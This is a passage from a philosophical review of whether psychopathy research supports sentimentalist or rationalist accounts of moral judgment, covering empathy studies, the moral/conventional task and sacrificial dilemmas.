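Sentimentalists can defend their view in a similar way. Kauppinen describes a version of sentimentalism in which emotions explain why certain moral rules spread through a society, while individuals learn the rules from others. Psychopaths who knew perfectly well what is right and wrong would not count against that version. He thinks the best evidence against Smith's version would be people who make genuine moral judgments without any of the relevant feelings, and that psychopaths are a doubtful example because they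 do have emotions, even if abnormal ones.

### Human reasoners and all reasoners

The claim that reasoning well requires feeling can mean that human beings need feeling to reason well, or that any reasoner would. Most people need pencil and paper to multiply two seven-digit numbers because human memory is limited, though multiplication itself doesn't require them. May thinks feelings are a similar aid for creatures who have to decide quickly with limited information, and that a creature with unlimited time and resources could make moral judgments without any emotions. Evidence from brain-damaged patients can support only the claim about human beings.

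That claim is enough for Coates to answer the argument from psychopaths, because psychopaths are human. It doesn't help with Nichols's intelligent Martians, who feel nothing for puppies and see nothing wrong with torturing them. (Artificial reasoners raise the same question.) If Martians can respond to reasons without feeling, a rationalist has to explain why they would come to object to the torture. If every reasoner needs feeling, then wholly unfeeling Martians can't be fully rational, but Nichols can change the example so that they have feelings about their own projects and none about puppies.

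The same problem affects Smith's test of whether fully rational agents would converge in what they want. Suppose psychopaths are less than fully rational because they lack certain feelings. To make one fully rational, we would have to supply those feelings, and if they include concern for other people, he may well come to want what the rest of us want. But a sentimentalist would expect that too, because people who care about the same things tend to want the same things. Smith needs agents to converge even when they start with different feelings, but Matthews doesn't, because he rejects Kant's idea of a moral rationality independent of human nature and can accept that the Martians may not want what we want.

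## How much emotion and empathy psychopaths lack

Nichols and Coates both argue from psychopaths' lack of feeling, but they draw opposite conclusions. The definition of empathy partly determines whether this deficit is large and whether it involves the feelings that matter to morality.

### Four kinds of empathy

Suppose a cyclist falls off his bike beside a bus stop and breaks his wrist. One woman in the queue winces and feels something like his pain, though she knows that it is his. Psychologists call this affective empathy. The man next to her gets so upset that he has to look away. This is personal distress, which is mainly about his own discomfort. Someone else feels sorry for the cyclist and wants to help him, which psychologists call empathic concern and philosophers usually call sympathy. A bystander may also simply work out that the cyclist is in pain and worried about getting home.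 This is cognitive empathy, which overlaps with theory of mind, the wider ability to work out what other people think, want and feel.

Recognizing another person's distress, sharing it and caring about the person can each occur without the others. A torturer has to know what hurts, and a good paramedic can care about an injured cyclist without wincing or getting upset. Sentimentalists also differ in which of these their theories need. Blair's theory requires only that people find others' distress unpleasant to witness. Someone who bases morality on compassion needs evidence that psychopaths lack concern for others.

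### What people report about themselves

The Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a common questionnaire, has separate scales for concern, personal distress, taking other people's perspectives and getting absorbed in fiction. Maibom knows of at least four studies in which psychopaths reported normal concern. One of them, *Emotional Empathy and Psychopathy in Offenders* (Domes, Hollerbach and colleagues, 2013), compared 90 male offenders, 28 of whom had high PCL-R scores, with 28 men who were not criminals. Maibom knows of only one study that found reduced concern, and only in "secondary" psychopaths, who tend to be anxious as well as antisocial.

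Burghart and Mier (2022), in *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, got a different result from much more data, pooling 72 articles on self-reported empathy and emotional awareness with 15,016 participants. Psychopathy correlated at -0.29 with concern for others, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation in reported concern. The correlation was -0.22 for perspective-taking and -0.14 for personal distress. But 66 of the 87 samples came from the general population and just 17 from prisons and similar settings, so the result mostly describes ordinary people with more or fewer psychopathic traits.

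Neither finding is easy to interpret. Psychopaths lie, so their claims to normal concern may be worth little. Maibom adds that they may not be lying, because someone who has never felt much concern may not know what the questions are about. In studies of the general population, researchers often measure both psychopathy and concern for others by questionnaire. A man who admits on one form that he is callous will probably admit on the next that he doesn't feel sorry for people, which would produce a correlation even if neither answer was very accurate.

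*Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* reports a correlation of -0.54 between psychopathic traits and self-rated cognitive empathy. When participants took a test of cognitive empathy instead, the correlation almost disappeared. People with these traits apparently understood others about as well as anyone else did, though they rated themselves as much worse at it. Psychopathic traits did correlate with the same test's measure of affective empathy, at about -0.35 after adjusting for age and gender.

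### Sweating and blinking

Physical reactions are harder to fake. In 1997, Blair and three colleagues measured how much psychopathic and non-psychopathic men sweated when they looked at pictures. Some pictures showed crying faces, some showed threats (a coiled snake, a shark's mouth and an angry face), and some showed neutral things such as books and a rolling pin. Sackris reports that the psychopaths responded significantly less than the other men to the crying faces, but no differently to the threats or the neutral pictures.

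This experiment is much better than one with crying faces alone, because the psychopaths' normal response to threats shows that their skin doesn't react weakly to everything. That response also counts against Larsen's suggestion that psychopaths have all the usual emotions in a fainter form, since they should then have reacted less to the snake too.

Other researchers have measured how hard people blink at a sudden noise, because people blink harder when they are looking at something that frightens them. When Levenston and colleagues showed prisoners pictures of victims in 2000, non-psychopaths blinked harder than usual and psychopaths blinked less hard. *Diagnosing callous-unemotional personality traits by heart rate orienting responses* tested people outside prison and found that those with more callous traits had smaller changes in heart rate when they saw pictures of distress, and rated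 the pictures as less moving.

It's less clear that psychopathy explains the weak reactions of criminals. *Reliability and Construct Validity of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory-Revised* cites an experiment in which prisoners sweated less than other people at the sight of someone in pain, regardless of how psychopathic they were. Perhaps prison, or a violent life before it, dulls the response. But the same article reports new data on Swedes who were not criminals, and among them the more coldhearted participants sweated less.

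Maibom's more basic objection is that these tests measure stress. People sweat more when they are aroused or afraid, and a stronger blink is also a sign of fear. Concern is a warm, soft feeling directed at somebody else, and a person can feel it without sweating. The paramedic who calmly splints the cyclist's wrist might look like a psychopath on these measures, while the man who couldn't bear to watch would look very empathetic. Maibom suggests that other people's pain may alarm us because it is an indirect sign of danger to ourselves. If that alarm is all psychopaths lack, many moral philosophers would not think the deficit very important.

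This is a good reason not to infer that psychopaths lack concern because their palms stay dry. It is a weaker objection to Blair's theory, which is about this sort of alarm. A child could learn from the alarm even if she only wanted the crying to stop. Personal distress is also unlikely to be all that psychopaths lack. In Burghart and Mier's data, psychopathic traits correlated about twice as strongly with low concern as with low distress, the reverse of what we would expect from Maibom's suggestion.

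Tasks that require people to process emotional material give even weaker support for a general deficit. Researchers recently pooled eight studies, mostly of male offenders, that measured psychopathy with both a version of Hare's checklist and a questionnaire. The correlation with emotional responsiveness was -0.01 for psychopathy overall and 0.02 for Factor 1 traits. But the tasks ranged from naming facial expressions to gambling and pressing buttons, so few had much to do with anyone's suffering.

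### Telling psychopaths to empathise

Harma Meffert and colleagues tried asking for empathy directly. According to Medical Xpress' *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* (2013), the Dutch authorities brought 18 criminals with psychopathy to a laboratory in Groningen for brain scans. The experiment had three parts:

1. The psychopaths and a comparison group watched short films of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. The researchers asked them to watch as they would watch a favourite film.
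2. They watched the films again, and this time the researchers asked them to really try to feel what one of the people was feeling.
3. The researchers did similar things to the participants' own hands, including slapping them, to find out which brain regions responded when it happened to them.

In the first part, the psychopaths' brain regions for actions, touch and emotion responded less than other people's. In the second part, the difference almost disappeared. Valeria Gazzola, one of the researchers, concluded that psychopaths may be less inclined to empathise but still able to.

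Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 male prisoners in a larger experiment, reported in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*. Of these prisoners, 37 scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. They all saw photographs of painful accidents, such as a finger caught in a door. The researchers told them to imagine the accidents happening to themselves before some blocks of pictures and to someone else before others.

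When the pain was supposed to be their own, the psychopaths' brains responded normally, and the anterior insula, which responds both to people's own pain and to the sight of other people's, responded even more than it did in prisoners with low scores. When the pain was supposed to be someone else's, the insula responded less, and there was more activity in the ventral striatum, which is involved in reward. Decety and colleagues suggest that psychopaths might enjoy other people's pain, but this activity is weak evidence of enjoyment because the ventral striatum also helps to direct behaviour towards goals of all kinds.

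Different instructions may explain why Meffert's psychopaths responded almost normally to another person's pain and Decety's did not. A person can imagine a door closing on a stranger's finger without trying to feel anything, but Meffert told participants to try to feel the pain. Two later experiments support this explanation. When Decety's group told psychopaths to feel with the victims or perpetrators of violence, the insula responded normally. Burghart and Mier describe a study in which 22 parolees, including those with high PCL-R scores, showed stronger brain responses to pictures of people in pain when researchers asked them to increase their concern.

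The scans can't establish that these men actually felt anything for anybody. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* accepts Meffert's reading but calls it somewhat speculative, because the evidence is purely neural. Decety and colleagues themselves point out that the regions in question seem to respond to striking events of every sort. An instruction to empathise may simply make people pay closer attention. The same doubt applies to the weak responses, which may show that psychopaths were bored rather than unfeeling. Nor do all samples show weak responses. In *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking*, female prisoners with higher psychopathy scores had no less activity than others when they saw people in pain, although their brain regions worked together differently. (Researchers haven't agreed on any brain abnormality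 that marks psychopaths out, either.)

Evidence from how people share money is harder to dismiss. *Empathy and altruistic behavior in antisocial violent offenders with psychopathic traits* (Mayer, 2018) had violent offenders and a comparison group watch neutral videos and videos meant to arouse empathy. After each video, participants played a dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money and the other has no say. The offenders gave less than the comparison group after both kinds of video, but both groups gave substantially more after the empathy videos than after the neutral ones. Not all of the offenders were psychopaths, and those with high psychopathy scores reported less empathy, so the group result doesn't show whether those offenders also became more generous.

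### Noticing suffering and losing interest

Brain scans are too slow to show what happens in the first second after someone sees a person in pain, but electrodes on the scalp are fast enough. In 2015, Decety, Lewis and Cowell found that psychopaths' first response to pictures of people in pain, which reflects turning one's attention to something, was normal. A later response called the late positive potential, which reflects continued attention, was much weaker than other people's. Maibom concludes that psychopaths notice suffering but don't find it very interesting.

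This fits the man with the knife, who knows that his victim is terrified and carries on. Brazil and colleagues found a similar pattern in psychopaths' responses to their own mistakes. But the evidence is mixed, because in a study of young offenders with psychopathic traits, an early electrical response to other people's injuries was already weak. The psychopaths in Levenston's study also seemed slow to turn their attention to emotional pictures of any kind.

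The timing matters because people appear to have some control over the later response. They can also empathise more when they have a reason to. Paying people, for instance, makes them more accurate about what others are feeling. Maibom thinks psychopaths may often be able to empathise and choose not to, as decent people do when they switch off a news report they find too upsetting. The comparison is only partly convincing, because people switch off the news when the suffering upsets them, and nothing suggests that psychopaths look away for that reason.

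### Knowing what others feel

Nichols and Kennett both assume that psychopaths read other people well. Blair's experiment with 25 psychopaths and 25 other people supports this, but it was too small to rule out a modest deficit. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found a correlation of -0.126 between psychopathic traits and success on theory-of-mind tasks. A study needs about 388 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and the typical study had only about a 20% chance.

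The deficit is real but small, accounting for less than 2% of the differences between people. It was about the same whether the task was to work out what someone was thinking or feeling. In prisons and psychiatric institutions alone, the correlation was -0.107 and no longer statistically significant, though it didn't differ reliably from the one in the general population. This is compatible with Nichols's view, because a deficit that small could hardly explain why somebody robs and beats people without remorse.

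The deficit may also be larger than it looks. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, people with psychopathic traits do as well as others when a task explicitly requires them to take someone's perspective, but considerably worse when it doesn't. Meffert found the same pattern for feelings. If the perspective-taking result holds up, psychopaths' trouble extends beyond emotion, because they also don't bother to consider what other people are thinking unless it is useful to them.

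Newer reviews still find a larger deficit in sharing other people's feelings (affective empathy) than in understanding them (cognitive empathy). *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* cites two meta-analyses that found deficits in both, with a slightly larger one in affective empathy. Shukla and Upadhyay (2025), in *Cold hearts and dark minds*, compared psychopathy with narcissism and Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate people coldly for one's own ends. Across 14 studies, psychopathy had the strongest link of the three to low affective empathy.

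### A capacity that psychopaths seldom use

If psychopaths can empathize but seldom do, they differ from neurological patients who have lost an ability. Sentimentalists can still draw considerable support from this. On Blair's theory, a child learns from the distress she responds to without trying, so a girl who could respond but usually doesn't would miss most of the training. But parents sometimes prompt a response by saying "Look, you've made him cry". The theory therefore predicts that callous children whose parents say this often, and get them to feel the other person's distress, will learn more than other callous children about what is special about harm.

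Prinz faces a harder problem, because he identifies moral beliefs with dispositions to feel. Suppose a psychopath disapproves of an assault only after an experimenter has told him to empathize with the victim. If that is enough for a moral belief, psychopaths are not morally blind. If it isn't, Prinz has to say how easily the feeling must come, and a strict standard could also deny moral beliefs about distant wars to the many ordinary people who hear about them without feeling much.

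Kennett can contrast the psychopath with Sinclair, who also didn't know how to respond to the sobbing person but worked at it. The psychopath could find out what it is like to be his victim but sees no reason to. That sounds like a failure to appreciate reasons. A sentimentalist will answer that the effort needs a motive, and that Sinclair's motive was concern, which the psychopath lacks. The instructed-empathy experiments don't settle this, because a man who feels someone's pain on request may still not care about that person.

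Meffert's colleagues suggest that therapy should aim to make psychopaths' empathy more automatic, though nobody yet knows how. If such a therapy worked, it would be a better test of whether morality rests on reason than any scan. If the patients came to think that hurting people was more seriously wrong than they had thought before, sentimentalists would have direct evidence that feeling shapes moral judgment, at least in adults like these. If they behaved better but their moral judgments stayed the same, feeling would seem to have given them a motive to act morally without changing what they judged to be wrong.

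## Whether psychopaths tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention

Nichols's argument works only if psychopaths judge badly as well as feel little. His main evidence that they judge badly is a study of ten men.

### Blair's studies of adults and children

In 1995, Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other patients in secure psychiatric hospitals. The psychopaths belonged to a legal category called Psychopathic Disorder, as *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* notes. That category was broader than Hare's, so Blair also rated the men on the PCL-R from their files. He left out four of its items, according to Sackris, and the psychopaths' adjusted scores averaged 31.6. Blair didn't report whether any of them fell below 30.

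Each man heard the usual stories about children at school and answered the standard questions, including whether the act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Six of the psychopaths did not distinguish moral from conventional transgressions the way the comparison group did. The psychopaths were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why the moral transgressions were wrong.

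Six of the ten men failed, but even if they had been a random sample of psychopaths, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The other four passed, which is a problem for the view that drawing the distinction requires a normal response to suffering, unless those four had one.

Blair had expected psychopaths to treat hitting like talking in class, as something wrong only because a rule forbids it. Instead, the men who failed to distinguish the two treated talking in class like hitting, as something wrong even if the teacher allows it. The table shows how three kinds of people would answer when the teacher has given permission.

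| | Hitting a classmate | Talking in class |
|---|---|---|
| Most people | Still wrong | All right |
| Someone who thinks all rules are conventional | All right | All right |
| Blair's psychopaths who failed | Still wrong | Still wrong |

Philosophers often describe psychopaths as if they belonged in the middle row. Levy, setting out the usual explanation of Blair's result, writes that psychopaths see no more reason to avoid causing suffering than to avoid parking on a double yellow line. Nichols's theory would also put them there, because it holds that a rule against hitting has no special standing unless feeling backs it. The theory doesn't explain why someone would think that a teacher can't suspend the rule against talking.

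Blair's own explanation was that the men wanted to be released, so they insisted that every rule must be respected, whatever anyone said, to show how thoroughly they had reformed. This explanation saves the theory, but if the men were telling the staff what they thought the staff wanted to hear, their answers are poor evidence of what they believed. Some philosophers instead accept the answers as sincere and conclude that psychopaths regard all rules as moral.

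Blair could reply that the other patients had just as much reason to look reformed, but they didn't claim that talking in class is wrong even with the teacher's permission. Someone who understood the difference between moral and conventional rules would also see that this claim is unlikely to impress a psychiatrist. That is a reasonable argument, but pathological lying is on Hare's checklist for psychopathy, so the two groups may have differed in how readily they faked their answers rather than in what they understood.

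Blair's 1997 study of children gives him better support. Children with psychopathic tendencies also drew a weaker distinction than the comparison children, but they erred in the direction he had predicted, being more inclined to accept a moral transgression once no rule forbade it. The children had no release to earn, so this difference from the adults would be expected if the adults had been trying to make a good impression. But children with psychopathic tendencies are not yet psychopaths, and some may only have been slow to learn the distinction.

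### A version that doesn't reward looking good

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to keep prisoners from calling every transgression a moral wrong just to seem upright. They gave 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy a list of transgressions and told them that half were wrong regardless of the rules, so prisoners could put only half the list in that category.

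Prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately they sorted the acts, but their intelligence did. Prisoners with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy, such as shallow feeling and lack of remorse, made more mistakes, and so did those with more of the antisocial traits. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there isn't enough evidence to infer that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

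This result doesn't strictly contradict Blair's. Suppose a man says that hitting, pulling hair, talking in class and wearing pyjamas to school are all wrong whatever the teacher permits, but thinks the first two are much worse. He fails Blair's task because he treats the last two as moral wrongs, but he passes the 2012 version because he puts the two worst acts in the moral half. Psychopaths could therefore rank wrongs much as other people do and still have strange views about which of them an authority can permit.

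Victor Kumar, a philosopher who thinks psychopaths have only a partial grasp of morality, objects that the new version is easier, and Levy agrees. Prisoners who are told that half the acts belong in each group know where to divide them. Even without understanding what makes some acts worse, a clever prisoner could also pick out the ones that people usually punish more severely.

The format makes the test easier, but that doesn't explain away the result. An easy test hides differences when nearly everyone does well on it, but scores on this one still varied with intelligence and some psychopathic traits, so they could have varied with psychopathy as a whole too. The small sample is a better reason for caution. With 109 people, the researchers had a good chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.25 but could easily have missed one half as large.

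Levy also uses the finding about emotional traits to defend Blair. He suggests that when prisoners can't work out an answer from what they know about other people, they have to rely on their own judgment, and their lack of feeling then leads them to make mistakes. This is possible, and the finding is the part of the study most favorable to sentimentalism. But antisocial traits also predicted mistakes, and it's harder to see why a lack of empathy would explain that. Prisoners who constantly break rules may have paid less attention to the task.

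### Whose opinion the task measures

A more serious objection, from Levy, is that the 2012 study in effect asked prisoners what normal people would think. Blair had asked the men whether they themselves thought an act would be wrong without the rule. An anthropologist can learn which acts a community considers gravely wrong, and classify new ones correctly, without believing that any of them are wrong. Psychopaths may have learned the pattern in the same way. On this view they know a good deal about morality but lack moral knowledge, because a person can't know that something is wrong without believing it.

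Levy predicts that psychopaths would deny that some moral rules are binding on them if researchers asked in the right way and the psychopaths had no reason to impress anyone. His argument differs from the internalist's, which infers that psychopaths lack moral beliefs from their lack of moral motivation.

*Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes a study that separated people's own standards from their beliefs about society's. American online workers read moral dilemmas, and some said whether they found an action acceptable while others said whether society would. The results suggest that psychopathy is associated with differences in both personal standards and beliefs about society's. The difference in personal standards gives Levy some support, but the difference in beliefs about society's counts against the idea that people with psychopathic traits have learned those standards perfectly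 and merely don't share them. However, the study tested online workers rather than prisoners, and moral dilemmas are harder to judge than stories about hitting a classmate.

### What other studies have found

Sackris overstates the case when he writes that every attempt to replicate Blair's 1995 result has failed. The five publications he cites include Blair's experiment on sweating at pictures of crying faces, which didn't use the moral/conventional task, and a study of sacrificial dilemmas. Levy says more cautiously that later work only partly supports Blair's result.

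In 2010, Mairead Dolan and Rachael Fullam published a study of adolescent offenders with conduct disorder that shows why the evidence is hard to summarise. Those high in psychopathy could say which transgressions were moral and which were conventional. But the adolescents could not reliably tell the two apart by whether an act would still be wrong if an authority allowed it. Whether they passed depends on whether the test is to sort acts correctly or to recognise which ones permission would make acceptable.

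Other young offenders with psychopathic traits also distinguished moral violations from breaches of social rules, according to an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. But their moral reasoning was abnormal in more ways than that of adults with such traits. The researchers suggest that moral reasoning may mature with age, or that adults may have become better at giving socially desirable answers.

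Blair explained psychopaths' failure by their wish to look good, but under the second suggestion, the same wish would explain their success. Since it can account for either result, anyone who relies on it needs independent evidence that the participants were putting on an act. Researchers could, for example, compare the answers psychopaths give anonymously with those they give when they think a parole board will read them.

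In a 2016 experiment by Samantha Fede and colleagues, which Sackris describes, psychopaths read words for acts such as stealing, charity and euthanasia and classified each act as wrong or not wrong. They were more likely than others to classify wrong acts as "not wrong". This is a kind of deficit, but the opposite of the one in Blair's patients, who were too strict. A single missing moral capacity would not obviously produce both mistakes.

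Psychopaths differ only slightly from other people across moral tests. Larsen quotes a 2018 meta-analysis in which Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld call the differences "by no means robust". In 2020, Larsen and two colleagues reviewed 25 years of research and concluded that psychopaths seem as able as other people to make moral judgments. This is fairly good evidence against a complete incapacity, but it doesn't rule out a modest deficit, or one that affects only some psychopaths.

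### The whipped sailor

All these studies assume that the task measures an understanding of morality. Turiel and his collaborators, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* calls social domain theorists, found that when a story has a victim, people give the full set of answers characteristic of moral transgressions, including that the act would be wrong at other times and places. If these answers always come together, any one of them is good evidence that someone is making a moral judgment.

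In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) argued that people don't always judge harmful acts to be wrong regardless of time, place or authority. Most earlier studies had used transgressions that young children meet at school, so Kelly and colleagues gave adults other examples. In one, an officer on a cargo ship three hundred years ago finds a sailor drunk on watch and gives him five lashes. Whipping was legal at the time, and almost everyone approved of it. About half the respondents said the whipping was all right, but far fewer said so when the same thing happened on a modern ship.

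The lashes hurt as much in either century, so if many people think they were acceptable when custom and law allowed them, harming a victim doesn't guarantee the characteristic answers. An act that hurts nobody can also prompt some of those answers, as in Nichols's example of a dinner guest who spits into his own glass.

Paulo Sousa and two colleagues defended a narrower claim, that harm brings out these answers when people also think it unjust. A respondent may have excused the officer because she thought the lashes were a fair punishment by the standards of the time. *On the Morality of Harm*, Stich, Fessler and Kelly's reply to this criticism, targets a cluster of claims often attributed to Turiel. The narrower claim is more plausible than that cluster, but it makes the task harder to use. If people treat harm as a moral matter only when it seems unjust, researchers would have to find out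 what a psychopath considers unjust before they could interpret his answers.

Levy adds that pinching somebody hurts but is probably less serious than parking across the entrance to a motorway at rush hour, and that boxers waive their right not to be punched. Some moral theories also make authority central. A believer who thinks cruelty is wrong because God forbids it has a moral view, even if most philosophers think the view is mistaken.

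Kumar answers that the features of moral judgment form a cluster. People typically represent a moral wrong as serious, general, independent of authority and objective, but a particular judgment can lack one of these features. Similarly, birds generally fly, and penguins are birds even though they can't. On this view the case of the whipped sailor is atypical, and asking about playground violence is still a good way to test for an ordinary grasp of morality.

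This is a good defence of the category, but it weakens any strict use of the test. If a judgment can be moral without one of the typical features, then Dolan and Fullam's adolescents, who sorted the acts correctly but had trouble with the questions about authority, might have had most of the concept. Kumar himself credits psychopaths with "proto moral judgments", which reflect a partial grasp of the concept, and he uses the same idea in the dispute over internalism. But the task does not show how many features a judgment can lack before it stops being moral.

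### How much understanding a correct answer requires

Levy thinks that independence from authority isn't unique to morality. A teacher can't make soup cold by announcing that it is, because that depends on the soup's temperature. Likewise, if hitting is wrong because it hurts, a teacher's permission doesn't make it acceptable when it still hurts just as much. To answer correctly that hitting would still be wrong with permission, a person has to know that people count causing pain as a reason against an act, but he can know this without being troubled by the pain.

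Psychopaths who pass the test have shown that they can identify what other people call moral wrongs, and perhaps that they know which facts distinguish these from breaches of convention, but not that they accept those facts as reasons. Adina Roskies, whom Wonderly discusses, doubts that people need to draw the moral/conventional distinction to make moral judgments, and thinks psychopaths' concepts could be impaired and still be moral concepts. If she is right, even the six men who failed the test in 1995 might have been making moral judgments.

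Nichols can no longer take it as established that psychopaths fail to tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention, and then ask which of their deficits explains the failure. He could instead rely on the reasons Blair's psychopaths gave, which mentioned victims less often than the other patients' reasons did. That finding is more directly relevant to his theory, and the 2012 study doesn't undermine it, because the prisoners in that study only had to sort the acts, not explain why they were wrong.

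## How psychopaths judge sacrificial dilemmas, and how they act

Nearly everybody knows that hitting a classmate is worse than talking in class, so a psychopath could give the usual answers by remembering what other people say. Sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several, are harder to answer from memory because people disagree about them. They also let researchers test whether weak feelings change a person's judgments.

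### Switches and footbridges

In the switch case, a runaway train car is heading for five railway workers. You can flip a switch to send it down another track, where it will kill one worker instead. In the footbridge case, you are standing on a bridge above the track next to a large stranger. You are too light to stop the car, but if you push him off, his body will stop it. *The mismeasure of morals* (Bartels and Pizarro, 2011) cites research in which as many as 90% of people refuse to push him. Most people find flipping the switch more acceptable, although either act kills one person to save five.

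The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues attribute the difference to emotion. They call direct physical harm "personal" and more remote harm "impersonal". The thought of pushing a man to his death arouses a strong aversion, which leads people to refuse. Flipping a switch arouses less aversion, so people are freer to decide by the number of lives saved. Psychologists call the choice to sacrifice one person "utilitarian", after the theory that we should do whatever produces the most well-being, though someone can make that choice without accepting the theory.

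If this explanation is right, a person who feels little at the thought of killing should push the stranger more readily, and should differ from other people mainly in the personal cases. As predicted, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex accept more of the personal sacrifices than other people do, but judge impersonal ones normally.

Sacrificial dilemmas are an odd test of moral competence because the unfeeling answer saves more lives, and a utilitarian would call it correct. If psychopaths choose that answer more often, that is some evidence that feeling influences moral judgments, but not that psychopaths judge badly.

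### Prisoners and students

*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared the answers of 14 psychopaths, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands to 21 dilemmas. All three groups accepted more impersonal sacrifices than personal ones, and the psychopaths' answers did not differ reliably from those of the other two groups. Yet during a stressful test, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other men but not in the psychopaths. Cima and colleagues concluded that people don't need normal emotions to make these moral judgments.

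Cima and colleagues' study was too small to support this firmly. With 14 psychopaths and 23 other offenders, it was likely to detect a difference only if that difference was nearly a standard deviation or more. The psychopaths were more willing to do the harm in 8 of the 11 personal dilemmas where it would benefit other people, but their answers varied too much for this to count as a reliable difference. The study also used a cut-off of 26 on the PCL-R instead of 30.

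Two years later, in *Utilitarian moral judgment in psychopathy*, Koenigs, Kruepke and colleagues compared 24 psychopathic Wisconsin prisoners, who scored at least 30, with 24 prisoners who scored no more than 20. They divided the psychopaths by anxiety because many researchers think that those with little anxiety have an inborn emotional deficit, while anxious ones become psychopathic in some other way. The table gives the average share of proposed actions that each group accepted.

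| Group | Impersonal | Personal |
|---|---|---|
| 24 non-psychopaths | 59% | 46% |
| 12 psychopaths with low anxiety | 73% | 58% |
| 12 psychopaths with high anxiety | 79% | 49% |

Both groups of psychopaths accepted reliably more impersonal actions than the non-psychopaths did, but only those with low anxiety accepted reliably more personal ones. Koenigs and colleagues see this as support for the emotional explanation. However, the two groups of psychopaths did not differ reliably on the personal cases in the ordinary comparison. Koenigs and colleagues got a clearer result when they compared the eight least anxious psychopaths with the eight most anxious. But their test seems to treat each man's ten answers as if they came from ten different men, which exaggerates the evidence.

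Psychopaths as a whole differed from the others more in the impersonal cases than in the personal ones. The emotional explanation predicts the opposite pattern, which is what brain-damaged patients show. Some of the impersonal cases did not involve saving lives. One was about lying on a tax return to save money, which a criminal may accept even if he feels as much horror at killing as most people do.

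The Dutch study's small sample is enough to explain its null result. Koenigs and colleagues attribute the result mostly to the study's lower cut-off for psychopathy. Ten of their own prisoners scored between 26 and 29, and these men accepted 59% of impersonal actions, the same as the non-psychopaths. But if psychopathy is a matter of degree, men with these scores should fall between the psychopaths and the non-psychopaths, and ten men are too few to show that they don't.

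Among students, psychopathic traits are more clearly linked to accepting sacrifices. Bartels and Pizarro gave 208 undergraduates 14 dilemmas and a psychopathy questionnaire with items such as "I like to see fist-fights". Psychopathy scores correlated at 0.38 with willingness to sacrifice someone, and the correlation held after adjusting for gender and for a tendency to give answers that look good. Bartels and Pizarro don't think these students cared more about saving lives. They point out that a man who likes the idea of pushing someone off a bridge would give the same answer as a sincere utilitarian. In one sample from Guy Kahane and colleagues' *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern for the greater good*, people who accepted more sacrifices had more callous and manipulative traits and, if anything, slightly less concern for others.

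Bartels and Pizarro suggest that prisoners may hide such a difference by trying to seem average, because they worry that their answers will affect their treatment. Some may do this, but the difference evidently still showed among the Wisconsin prisoners.

If weak feeling explains the students' answers, weak bodily reactions should account for much of the link between psychopathic traits and accepting sacrifices. *Somatic Marker Production Deficits Do Not Explain the Relationship between Psychopathic Traits and Utilitarian Moral Decision Making* tested this with the kind of bodily signal that Damasio thinks guides decisions. People with more psychopathic traits again accepted more sacrifices, but weak bodily signals did not explain why. This rules out the simplest emotional explanation but leaves others open, because someone can feel compassion without sweating.

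### Judging and choosing

Perhaps psychopaths agree with everyone else about what is acceptable, but would act differently. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) tested this in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*. They asked 102 French students, 91 of them women, two questions about each of ten dilemmas. In one, deadly fumes are spreading towards 53 hospital patients, and the ventilation system could divert the fumes into a room where one patient is asleep. The students said whether it was acceptable to divert the fumes and whether they would do it.

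Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would make the sacrifice, but no more likely to call it acceptable. The difference came from callous and manipulative traits. Students who scored ten points higher on these traits had about 50% higher odds of choosing the sacrifice.

The evidence for this apparent gap between judgment and choice is thin. The effect of total psychopathy on choice only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). Tassy and colleagues also didn't test whether the effect on choice was reliably larger than the effect on judgment, as their conclusion requires.

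Tassy and colleagues think earlier studies disagreed because some asked for a judgment and others asked what people would do. They say psychopaths answered the first kind of question normally, which is the kind they take Cima and colleagues to have asked, and the second kind abnormally. But Cima and colleagues also asked "Would you", so the wording can't explain their result. And *Moral identity in psychopathy* (Glenn, Koleva and colleagues, 2010) found that people with more psychopathic traits approved of more sacrifices even when the question was whether an act was morally appropriate.

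People in general do answer the two questions differently. In studies pooled in *Beyond Trolleyology*, people paid less attention to moral norms when they said what they would do than when they judged what was acceptable, but were also more reluctant to act. In the footbridge case, these tendencies affect answers in opposite directions, so comparing the two questions can miss both.

### What the pooled studies show

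The most useful summary is a meta-analysis that Larsen quotes, *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016), which combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with utilitarian answers to dilemmas, which accounts for about 2.6% of the differences in people's answers.

They also looked at tests of moral reasoning in the tradition of Kohlberg. In one, people consider whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and they are scored on the reasons they consider important rather than on their verdict. Someone who appeals to human rights scores higher than someone who worries about punishment. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.10 with poorer reasoning, which accounts for about 1% of the variation and was not statistically significant on its own. One study from 1977 found that psychopaths reasoned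 better than other people.

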